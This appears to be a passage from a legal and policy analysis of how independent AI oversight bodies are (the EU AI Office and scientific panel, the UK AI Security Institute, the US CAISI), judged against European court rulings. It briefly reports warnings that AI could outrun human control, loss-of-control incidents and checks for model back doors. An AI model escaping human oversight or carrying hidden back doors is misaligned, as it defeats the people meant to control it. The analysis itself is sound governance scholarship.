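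It makes sense to demand more independence from government when the government is using the AI. The German Länder made a similar distinction in data protection, but the Court rejected it in 2010. Legislators could make the distinction again only because no general rule of EU law requires product regulators to be completely independent.

The EDPS, the EU's data protection authority, supervises the AI that the EU's own institutions use. Wiewiórowski, who led it, said that it had created an AI unit organisationally independent of its data protection staff. The EDPS also acts as the notified body for certain biometric systems, so it may certify a system for an EU institution and later have to investigate that same system. Separating the AI unit from the data protection staff does not resolve this conflict.

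### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, which includes the Strasbourg court, has a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 26 requires each party to have at least one oversight mechanism that works "independently and impartially" and has the powers, expertise and resources it needs. Like Article 70 of the AI Act, it does not expressly ban instructions.

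The EU, Britain and the United States signed the convention when it opened for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, to enter into force, and it still lacked them in late 2025. Even in force, it would do little for a safety institute's independence. Article 26 covers whoever oversees compliance with the convention, so a government could give that job to a human rights body and leave its model testers inside a ministry.

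### Who picks the notified body

Notified bodies depend on the industry for work, so its influence over them is a bigger worry than governments' influence. The European Commission's *Article 31* requires them to be independent of the developer whose system they assess, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in that system. Their managers and assessors may not take a direct part in designing or marketing high-risk AI, or do consultancy work that conflicts with their independence.

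These rules resemble those for financial auditors but have gaps. Article 31 neither limits the share of its income a notified body may earn from one client nor requires rotation. The developer normally chooses and pays the body, as in Gujarat's old pollution audits.

The Omnibus introduced a little-noticed exception. The European Commission's *Article 75*, as amended, makes the AI Office responsible for assessing some high-risk systems before they go on sale. The Act must require outside assessment of these systems, and most are either built on the developer's own general-purpose model or belong to a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. The developer still pays the body directly, but the Commission can take the work away at once if the body does it badly.

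This is close to the British skilled-person review. It will cover few systems at first. Article 75 does not specify whether the Commission may consider the developer's preference when it picks the body. If the Commission just confirmed the developer's suggestion, the developer would in practice be choosing its own assessor.

### Testing models for the Commission

Article 75 concerns finished AI systems. For the general-purpose models underneath them, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office conduct evaluations after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Office may do so when it cannot tell from a developer's documents whether the developer is complying, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning those serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to run the evaluation for it.

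The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has applied since August, lets the Commission ask for everything the developer's own employees can access, including the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the testers are doing. The developer must not impose limits that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. The most open voluntary arrangements, such as METR's access at Anthropic, aim for similarly deep access, but the company can end them.

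The Office still decides whether to use its access power. Article 92 does not require a test before each release or require the Office to publish what it finds.

The regulation also lists what the Commission must consider when it judges whether an expert is independent:

- whether the expert and a developer share owners, managers, staff or resources
- whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the preceding 12 months
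- whether the Commission has appointed the expert before

The Commission has to weigh these facts, but none of them automatically excludes an expert. That flexibility is probably necessary, because almost anyone who has tested an unreleased model first had to sign a confidentiality agreement, which is a contract with a developer. A strict 12-month ban would rule out many of the people who know most about the work.

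A developer can object to an expert but cannot name a replacement. The Commission may end the appointment if the developer's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" shows that the expert does not qualify, or if changed circumstances put the expert's independence in serious doubt. So a developer cannot easily get rid of a tester it dislikes, as it could under voluntary access, where this was one of the main weaknesses.

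All these criteria concern ties to industry. The regulation does not make the experts independent of the Commission, which selects them and can reappoint them. The list of things to consider does include previous work for the Commission, presumably because an expert who depends on reappointment may want to please the Commission.

### The Code of Practice

Most outside testing will happen without an order from the Commission. Developers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Under the Code, qualified independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the developer's own tests. The developer may skip external testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early and found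 no suitable evaluators.

To qualify under the Code, evaluators need expertise in the risk, skill in testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to keep commercial secrets. The Code relies on the word "independent" alone to cover shares in the developer, fees from it and the hope of being hired again. The Commission's own experts therefore face more detailed questions about their ties to developers than evaluators chosen by developers do, although the danger that an evaluator will favour the developer is greatest when the developer chooses.

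The Code does better on publication. After release, developers must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally may not delay publication by more than 30 working days. An evaluator with such access would have a firmer right to publish than METR had when OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed its post. But the Code binds only developers that sign it, and Meta declined to sign when it was published.

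### Sixty advisers

Members of the Act's scientific panel "shall neither seek nor take instructions from anyone" in their work, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 68*. Legislators left this ban out of Article 70, so the Act gives its clearest protection to a group of advisers but not to the authorities that can order a product off the market.

The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Applications had been open from June to September 2025 (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). Most members are academics. The list in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* includes Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. On 9 October 2026 the panel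 held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of models and on AI that improves itself.

#### Ties to developers

The conflict-of-interest rules for the scientific panel became looser during drafting. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* quotes a draft under which experts could have no "financial or other interests" in a developer. The final version, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), bars experts from being employed by a developer, or from having a contract with one if the contract could affect their independence. They must declare other interests, including those of close relatives, and the declarations are public. An expert who owned shares in a developer would have to declare them, but the text does not expressly require the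 expert to sell them.

The rule is also unclear about a member whose employer has the contract. Marius Hobbhahn, another member, co-founded Apollo Research, which is sending evaluators to work inside OpenAI. Members serve in a personal capacity and the regulation refers to the expert's own contracts, so read literally, it would not disqualify an organisation's staff because of the organisation's contract. Someone in that position should at least stay out of any work on the client's models, and the regulation does require the Commission to consider conflicts when it assigns tasks.

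In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, ICCL warned that developers could overturn decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial, and cited a recent pharmaceutical case in which a company had done so. ICCL thought conflicts of interest would be impossible to manage because industry had put so much money into academia and think tanks. That seems too pessimistic for a panel of 60, where one member can easily step aside for another. But the risk of court challenges is a good reason to be strict about conflicts, because a developer that wants to contest a fine will search every member's declaration of interests for grounds.

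#### Ties to the Commission

Panel members serve short terms of two years, and the Commission decides whether to renew them, so a member who wants another term has some reason to be agreeable to the Commission. The Commission also appoints the chair and vice-chair, though on the panel's recommendation, and chooses which members work on each task. The AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure.

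This panel depends on the AI Office much as Austria's data protection commission depended on the Chancellery, but the commission supervised the Chancellery, while the panel advises the Office. An adviser can reasonably depend on its client for a secretariat, but that dependence becomes a problem when the advice is unwelcome.

That would be most likely with a qualified alert, the panel's formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk. Members can prepare one without being asked, but it needs a simple majority, 31 of the 60. The AI Office must then decide within two weeks whether to act, and it may close the alert without acting. If the panel needs information from a developer for one of its tasks, a third of its members, 20, must support the request. The Office can refuse the request if it gives reasons.

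The regulation provides fees for tasks that the AI Office requests from panel members, but not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative, which is another small sign that the Office sets the agenda. The panel's opinions are public by default, with exceptions for trade secrets and for the EU's "strategic interests". The regulation doesn't define those interests, so the Commission could use that exception to withhold an opinion it found awkward.

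### Who can instruct the AI Office?

In 2023 the Parliament wanted the AI Office to be a separate body. Its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed giving it its own legal personality, funding and staff, according to PYMNTS's *MEPs push for new office to enforce the EU's AI rulebook*. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* says that, under the Parliament's position, the office would have acted independently and answered to the Parliament and the member states' governments. Competition Policy International's *EU Looks To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments* noted that some conservative members and some governments had already resisted the idea of an AI enforcement agency.

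The Commission then set up the present Office by its own decision in January 2024. The Act defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission and adds that any reference to the AI Office means the Commission. The Office is therefore legally part of the Commission, and its staff work in the department responsible for digital policy. The EU's staff rules forbid officials to take instructions from any government or anyone else outside their institution, but they still have superiors within it, like other civil servants.

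The head of the Office is one of these officials. The Commission appoints the head and can move them to another post "in the interest of the service", and it can retire senior officials early on the same ground. An official could challenge such a decision before the EU's General Court, but would have no fixed term to rely on. This is roughly the ordinary civil service protection that the Court of Justice of the European Union found inadequate for Spain's tax tribunal in *Banco de Santander*.

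The Parliament and the governments adopt the EU budget, and the Commission decides how much of its own staff and running costs to spend on the Office. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records that the Parliament asked for adequate staff, money and technical resources for the Office during the Omnibus negotiations. Under the Austrian judgment, the lack of a separate budget would not be enough on its own for the Office to fail the standard for data protection authorities. Combined with the Commission's control over the Office's staff and head, it means the Office would clearly fail that standard.

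The Omnibus expanded the AI Office's responsibilities by making it the only supervisor of many systems that developers build on their own models, and of AI in very large platforms and search engines. The Office also gained investigatory powers, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Article 75 does not require the Office to supervise those platform systems "independently, impartially and without bias", as national authorities would have had to.

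### Is the Commission's own independence enough?

The best defence of this arrangement is that the Commission, unlike a national ministry, must be "completely independent" under the EU treaties, which forbid its members to take instructions from any government. A French minister who wanted to protect a French developer could not lawfully order the AI Office to clear the developer's model. A national institute inside a ministry has no such protection from its own government. The Commission has also enforced competition law for decades while making policy, and few people think it has been too gentle with large companies.

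The Court of Justice provides a further check, because it can cancel, reduce or increase a fine on a developer under the Act. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted this kind of arrangement in principle. In a 2011 case about Menarini, an Italian diagnostics company, it found that a competition authority's fine did not violate the European Convention on Human Rights, because judges could fully review the decision.

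But judicial review mostly protects developers, since a member of the public who thinks the Office should have tested a model would usually have no decision to challenge in court. The treaties' guarantee is also limited, since it protects the Commission from outsiders but doesn't protect its testers from the Commission.

That matters more because the Commission promotes the AI industry as well as supervising it. The AI Office leads the Apply AI Strategy, which aims to get more European organisations to use AI, and the wider AI Continent Action Plan, according to a copy of its official page on Longterm Wiki. In a news item on the Commission's page about the scientific panel, the Office invites European AI companies to present their products to a network that helps businesses adopt technology. The same official could therefore be looking for faults in a European model and helping its developer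 find customers.

The Commission also negotiates trade agreements for the EU, and the developers of the most advanced models are mostly American. A finding against one of them could disrupt trade talks with the United States or strengthen the Commission's position in them, so the AI Office might face pressure either to make such a finding or to avoid it. The conflict is less direct than in *Sramek v Austria*, since nobody at the AI Office works for a developer, but its testers and the trade negotiators answer, several levels up, to the same commissioners.

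How serious this is depends on the standard. The Office is easily independent enough of developers in practice to pass a functional test, because they don't pay it, choose its experts or control its access. It probably also meets the looser standard for investigators in *Tunç*, provided that outsiders can see its methods. It fails any test that requires politicians to have no lawful way to influence a finding.

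Suppose that the AI Office's testers find, during tariff talks, that an American model gives real help to people planning cyberattacks, and a commissioner asks the Office to hold the finding back for two months. The request comes from inside the Commission, so it does not breach the treaty's ban on outside instructions. Article 92 sets no deadline for publishing, and the developer is unlikely to complain. If the scientific panel learned of the risk, 31 of its members could send the Office an alert, and the Office would have two weeks to decide whether to act.

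## The UK AI Security Institute measured against the tests

The UK AI Security Institute can only ask developers to let it test their models, whereas the EU can fine a developer that refuses to let the AI Office test a model. The Institute has still become one of the most experienced government testers since it opened in November 2023. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after, all in voluntary collaboration with developers, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament.

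By the standards of the European rulings, which don't bind it, the institute does badly on nearly everything a law could guarantee but considerably better on what it has published.

### A team that the Prime Minister can move

The AI Security Institute describes itself on its website as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A directorate is a large team of civil servants with no legal personality. A developer that signs an agreement with the institute is therefore, in law, dealing with the government, and the institute could not take a minister to court.

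The description is also out of date. On 22 July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham divided the technology department's work among other departments and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) mentions the institute once, in a sentence that also announces the move of AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services. The reorganisation also created an AI Taskforce alongside the institute, to drive the government's AI strategy and unlock AI's opportunities for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation".

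Burnham could do this by announcement because no statute said where the institute belonged. Nothing suggests that he meant to weaken it, and being close to the Prime Minister probably gave it more influence. But a later Prime Minister could just as easily merge it into the taskforce or close it. EU law required safeguards for the people in charge when Hungary and Spain reorganised their regulators, but the institute's leaders had no such safeguards.

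The institute cannot compel developers to give it access, and Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that if it finds a serious risk, it can only advise the developer to fix it.

### What ministers may order

No law stops a minister from telling the institute what to test, when to report or whether to publish. Its staff have some protection as civil servants. The Civil Service Code requires them to base their advice on evidence and not to mislead ministers or Parliament, and anyone under pressure to break the code can complain to an independent commission. If testers found that a model refused 60% of dangerous requests, a minister who ordered them to report 95% would be asking them to break the code.

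The code does much less to prevent silence. It forbids officials to release government information without permission, so a minister could probably delay a report, keep it private or prevent any follow-up without asking anyone to lie.

Ministers openly direct parts of the institute's work. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), an announcement by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, says that Burnham asked the institute to publish a letter that afternoon and that he offered its evaluators to AI companies. It also says the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

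Much of this is normal in government. Even the EU's energy directives, which give regulators strong protection, let ministers set general policy. A public promise about when the institute will publish technical work is more of a problem. A scientist who found a flaw in the proposed standards a week before the summit would know that the Prime Minister had already told other governments to expect them.

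The institute plainly fails the standard set in *Commission v Austria*, where even a head of government's unlimited right to information was incompatible with independence. However, there is no public evidence that a minister has changed any of the institute's evaluation results.

### Directors without terms

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell direct the institute, which also has a chair and a vice-chair. No statute creates these posts, so none sets out how the government must fill them, how long anyone serves or what would justify a dismissal.

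The most recent appointment shows how informal this is. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), a news story of 23 September, gives no length of term, selection process or grounds for removal. The government could presumably end the appointment just as informally.

If the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the reasoning in the Slovak energy case, it would let the government choose the institute's leaders but object to the missing rules. The directors have, at most, the ordinary civil service protection that the court found too weak in *Banco de Santander*.

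The European Court of Human Rights was more lenient in *Campbell and Fell*, where it accepted a minister's practice of leaving prison board members in their posts as enough protection. Britain could make the same argument for the institute, but three years is very little time for a reliable custom to form. The custom would also have to hold when a minister was angry about a report.

### The adviser who was also the tester

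Until the end of September 2026, Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office described both roles as full-time. She helped to build the institute's testing programme as chief technology officer. Her work as adviser covered national security, public services and economic growth, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, credited her with establishing AI Growth Zones across the country.

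In these zones, the government speeds up planning permission and other approvals for data centres. When Narayan gave evidence in July 2026, Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons business committee, said that many of the zones' beneficiaries were American companies. Narayan defended the zones as "foundational" and put the private investment in them at more than £28 billion, according to the transcript of the hearing, the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). The unreleased models that the institute most needs to test come from the most advanced American developers.

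The problem in *Sramek v Austria* was that one panel member worked under an official who represented a party to the case. Leung's position was less troubling because she worked for no developer. Her dual role also had an advantage, since a Prime Minister could hear about an alarming result from someone who understood how the testers had got it. But a reasonable observer could still wonder how an adviser responsible for attracting AI investment would receive a damning test of a likely investor's model, especially when she helped to lead the team that ran the test.

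Leung gave up both roles for personal reasons. Her new roles are a better combination, because as vice-chair she is less directly involved in the testing, and she advises the taskforce on security rather than on growth in general. The overlap remains, though, since a senior figure at the institute still serves a taskforce whose purpose is to promote the technology. Burnham's new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, is also meant both to unlock AI's opportunities and to manage it safely.

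Ministers have sometimes mixed promoting growth with assessing risk when describing the institute. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), another written answer to Parliament, described the institute in March 2026 as working with security and government experts to make sure AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth", and with companies on the risks. This may have been loose drafting, but it is an odd way to describe a body whose most useful finding might be that a profitable product should be delayed.

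How much these growth aims matter depends on which European case one applies. The British government controls no leading AI developer, so the institute might pass the narrow rule in the Polish rail case. But it would fail under the reasoning in the 2010 German data protection case, where a government's economic interest in a company was alone enough to count as a danger.

The institute also does research with Google DeepMind, a company it tests. It announced a new research agreement with the company on its website under the heading "Deepening our partnership". Joint research is probably the quickest way for public scientists to learn how the newest models work, and refusing it would leave the institute knowing less without making it much more neutral. A sensible compromise would be to keep staff on a joint project from testing the partner's models, in the spirit of the EU's rules for outside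 experts.

Staff also move between developers and the institute. Leung had worked at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, one of the institute's first research leaders, came from Google DeepMind. Parliament is more worried about moves out of government. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about one such move in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken what she called a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research.

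ARIA is not the institute, so the case is not evidence about the institute's testers. But one of Onwurah's questions, whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to solve, applies to them directly. For the institute, answering it would mean deciding how soon a tester may take a job with a developer, and whether someone who has just left a developer may test its models. Publishing clear answers would cost almost nothing and would need no legislation.

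### Money from the state

The institute's funding is well protected from developers. Taxpayers provide about £66 million a year, and Narayan said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech on 12 October, that it had over a hundred technical staff. Developers can't threaten the money that pays those staff, though they can refuse to give the institute access to a model.

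The institute has much less protection from ministers. The latest Budget provided £500 million for purposes including testing frontier AI, building cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The announcement did not break down either figure, so the public couldn't tell from it how much the institute would get.

EU data protection authorities must have separate, public annual budgets, and the British announcement shows why this is useful. If ministers cut the institute's budget by £10 million after an awkward report and gave the money to hospital cyber defences, the combined total would stay the same, and the government could truthfully say it was spending as much as ever on AI security.

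### What the institute has published

The institute's publications are less cautious than they would probably be if ministers or developers controlled it. One of its studies compared the hacking abilities of leading closed models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

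The finding was awkward for the government. Narayan had told MPs in July that he wanted AI to repeat the success of open-source software, which lets a child with a cheap computer build useful things for almost nothing. But criminals can also use capable open models, and no company can withdraw or monitor them. The finding doesn't prove Narayan wrong, since cheap access has benefits, but a minister with his hopes seems unlikely to have ordered it.

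The institute has also published evidence against itself, disclosing its July testing incident within weeks. In its October report on the incident, it publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which it depends on for access.

#### The letter to the Prime Minister

The strongest warning came in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), a four-page letter from the institute's directors dated 29 November 2026. Downing Street published it the next day, after Burnham had read parts of it aloud to the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of Commons committees question the Prime Minister. Byrne took part, and his *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

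The directors wrote in their letter that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could ever build more capable AI without human involvement. Their main conclusion, which they held with the same uncertainty, was that on the current course AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. They also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

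The letter is good evidence of candour, because it gave the head of government a frightening message in public without leaving out the doubts. It is weaker evidence that its writers could contradict ministers, because Burnham himself asked for it to be published. He had already promised in September to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency, and he used the letter to launch four principles for an international agreement.

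A letter that embarrassed the government would show more, such as one concluding that a model already in use across the civil service was unsafe. The directors could write to Burnham with that conclusion, and the code would require them to be honest about it. But they could not publish the letter on their own authority, and if Burnham kept it private, nobody outside would know it existed.

#### Good work as a substitute

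Under the Strasbourg court's approach in *Tunç*, a thorough investigation that outsiders can examine may make up for a moderate lack of independence. Some of the institute's work fits this well. *Science* published the institute's experiments on how AI models persuade people, so other researchers can criticise the methods and try to repeat the results.

The institute's pre-release tests are harder to examine because some of the results go only to the developer and to ministers. *Tunç* does not help with those tests, and all the weaknesses in the institute's legal position affect a private assurance that a model is safe.

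### A promised statute

The government once intended to give the institute a legal basis. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cited press reports that a planned bill would make developers' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, meaning one that a department funds but doesn't run from day to day. Ministers' public statements then became steadily less definite:

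- In July 2024 the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, promised to seek legal requirements for developers of the most powerful models. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, notes that no such bill had appeared more than two years later.
- In reply to a Commons committee, the government promised to put the institute "on a statutory footing", with the aim of strengthening its voluntary work with developers. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* summarises the reply.
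- In July 2025 an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. *AI Security Institute* (Clark, 2025), the minister's answer, praised AI's economic benefits and the work of existing regulators, and did not mention the institute.
- In April 2026 *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) answered a question about compulsory independent assessments by describing the institute's role as building evidence to inform the government.
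- At the Labour Party's conference that autumn, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as reported by Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.
- In his speech on 12 October, he said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

Narayan argued at the conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power and data centres to build such a system and copyright law made it illegal to train one there. Breese quotes a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law, since a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners but probably not a prosecution. The argument also doesn't address the institute's problem, which is that most of the models it needs to test come from abroad. A British rule against building them wouldn't help it examine one already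 on sale in Britain.

In his October speech, Narayan praised the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills, as proof that laws achieve little without expert institutions to enforce them. He was right, and the institute is the kind of institution he meant. But Parliament also gave those inspectors a legal right to enter the mills, so the example makes a better case for legislation than he may have intended. The institute has experts but no comparable right of access to models, and in the autumn an American request kept new models from it for 17 days.

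Ministers may hesitate over compulsory powers because voluntary access has produced a great deal, or because they want to agree on international rules first. Neither reason explains why there is no simple statute giving the institute's leaders fixed terms and the institute a right to publish, since such a statute would impose no obligations on companies.

### What Parliament asked for

Two parliamentary committees reported on AI in autumn 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September, after an inquiry of more than a year. It found that many British regulators dealt with parts of the problem but none coordinated them, and it called for an AI bill and a new regulator. Rijo counts 20 formal recommendations in the report. Under the committee's proposals, high-risk systems would need approval before use, the regulator could take dangerous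 ones off the market, and the law would prohibit very powerful systems that might escape human control.

The committee's main concern was harm that people already suffer, such as software that wrongly flags workers for discipline. The regulator it proposed would be independent. The government had two months to respond.

The business committee, which Byrne chairs, came to the subject through a dispute about access to the institute. The committee asked in July to meet the institute. On 7 September, Byrne wrote to de Zoete that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months and that the date finally offered fell in a parliamentary recess (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," he added, and he demanded a reply by 15 September.

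The institute was changing departments that July, which may excuse part of the delay. Byrne copied his complaint to Narayan. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) replied to a later letter from Byrne about regulation, welcomed the committee's work and said that "the full range of potential interventions" was under consideration, but did not mention the delay. The institute gave evidence on 13 October. According to Byrne, senior officials admitted in that session that the government had not decided how or when to act. His comments appear in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

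Two months matters more for this institute than for most government teams, though it is not a scandal. In the 2010 German case, the court relied on parliament to hold an authority independent of ministers to account. The institute has no statutory duty to report to Parliament, so if it ever separated from ministers, the arrangement would have to include regular hearings from the start.

On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689, 2026). The committee calls the institute's work "invaluable" but says it isn't enough, because voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The report lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models, to have developers' safety claims independently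 checked, and to stop a release.

The committee's statement that the institute "is not a regulator" suggests that it had another body in mind for those powers, with the institute supplying the expertise. The government, accountable to Parliament, would decide how much risk to accept. There are good reasons for this division. Testers who don't also decide on a release have less to gain or lose from their results, and a company may talk more freely to scientists who can't fine it.

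Burnham moved closer to the committee's position on 30 November. One of his four principles is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the developers' offices, and Byrne told him that the principles echoed the report. But Burnham was still offering companies the institute's help, which they are free to refuse.

In both Burnham's principles and the committee's ten gaps, "independent" means independent of developers. Neither covers the institute's independence from ministers. If Parliament gave the institute, as it now stands, a legal right of access, the power would in law belong to the Cabinet Office. A minister could then order a test of a company that had fallen out with the government, or quietly call one off for a company about to build a data centre.

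## The American and German institutes measured against the tests

The American government appears to have interfered more with its AI safety institute than the British government has with its own. It dismissed one director within days and reportedly told the institute to stop publishing reports on leading models. Germany's institute started work only in summer 2026, so it has no comparable record yet.

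Neither country has a law protecting its testers from ministers. In the United States, the president's control over agencies has also been growing, whereas the EU Court has repeatedly ruled that German authorities were too exposed to political influence.

### Three names in three years

The American institute began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication. The Biden administration set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. FedScoop, which covers government technology, noted in 2026 that Congress had never formally authorised the AI institute.

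On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported. A week earlier, he had said that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but that "we're not going to regulate it". The centre's new mission included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

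In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). That is probably why the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name alone does no harm, but Wählisch sees the changes of 2025 as proof that a new administration can easily redirect an institute.

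The centre lost two directors in 2026. The government hired Collin Burns to run it in April and dismissed Burns in less than a week (24matins, 2026, *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va*). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and gave no public reason. The resignation left the centre without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*) and still held that role in November, according to the Associated Press.

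EU law would have required a reason for dismissing the head of a telecoms or energy regulator so abruptly. No American statute set a term for Burns or listed grounds for removal.

### What the centre does now

NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes the centre as industry's main contact in the government for testing commercial AI. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for back doors.

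The same page still lists defending American technology against foreign regulation as part of the centre's job. A tester who found a serious danger in an American model would therefore give foreign regulators an argument that the centre is supposed to resist. The centre's mission includes the interest in protecting national companies that worried the EU Court in the 2010 German case.

In June 2026 the administration reportedly directed the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays this from a *Wall Street Journal* story that cited several people familiar with the matter. The centre did announce an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. If the instruction allowed reports on Chinese models but not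 on American ones, the published reports would together mislead the public, even if each were accurate, because they would show only the weaknesses of America's competitors.

According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press story from November, two former officials said anonymously that the centre's officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the government might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the request.

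Both sides could be right, since the British institute probably also gained influence when it moved closer to the Prime Minister. But one disadvantage of an informal reporting line is that no document limits what the White House may ask to see or when. The EU Court found the Austrian Chancellor's right to information too broad even though it was written down.

The staff have also lost a written safeguard. In August the Commerce Department removed explicit bans on political interference from its Scientific Integrity Policy, according to a letter to Lutnick that Senator Wyden's office (2026) published in October. The letter is mainly about census data and does not mention AI, but it lists NIST among the agencies whose data the public relies on. A British official under pressure to misreport a result can still appeal to the Civil Service Code.

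The centre may not be the government's most important tester. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), promising not to stifle AI with "overly burdensome regulation". heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes a voluntary framework under which the National Security Agency (NSA), the cyber defence agency CISA and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark. The NSA, an intelligence agency, will use it to decide which new models count as frontier models.

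Some secrecy is sensible, because a published test of hacking ability could help hackers. But outsiders can't inspect the NSA's work, so its quality can't make up for a lack of independence under *Tunç*.

### A bill that doesn't protect the director

The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, would establish the centre in law. The centre would stay inside NIST and become the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the bill, which has support from both parties.

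In the version introduced in June, the Commerce Secretary, acting through an under secretary, appoints the director. The director must have suitable experience, but the bill sets no term of office and no grounds for removal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the principle that the power to appoint an official includes the power to remove them unless a statute provides otherwise. The next director could therefore lose the job as quickly as Burns did. The bill does not meet the requirement in the Slovak energy case that the law define the grounds for dismissal.

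The bill would make some other improvements. The director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council, bypassing the Commerce Department. The department would have to report to two congressional committees each year on the centre's budget and priorities. The director could also choose to publish an evaluation, but may not feel free to make that choice because the Secretary can dismiss the director at will.

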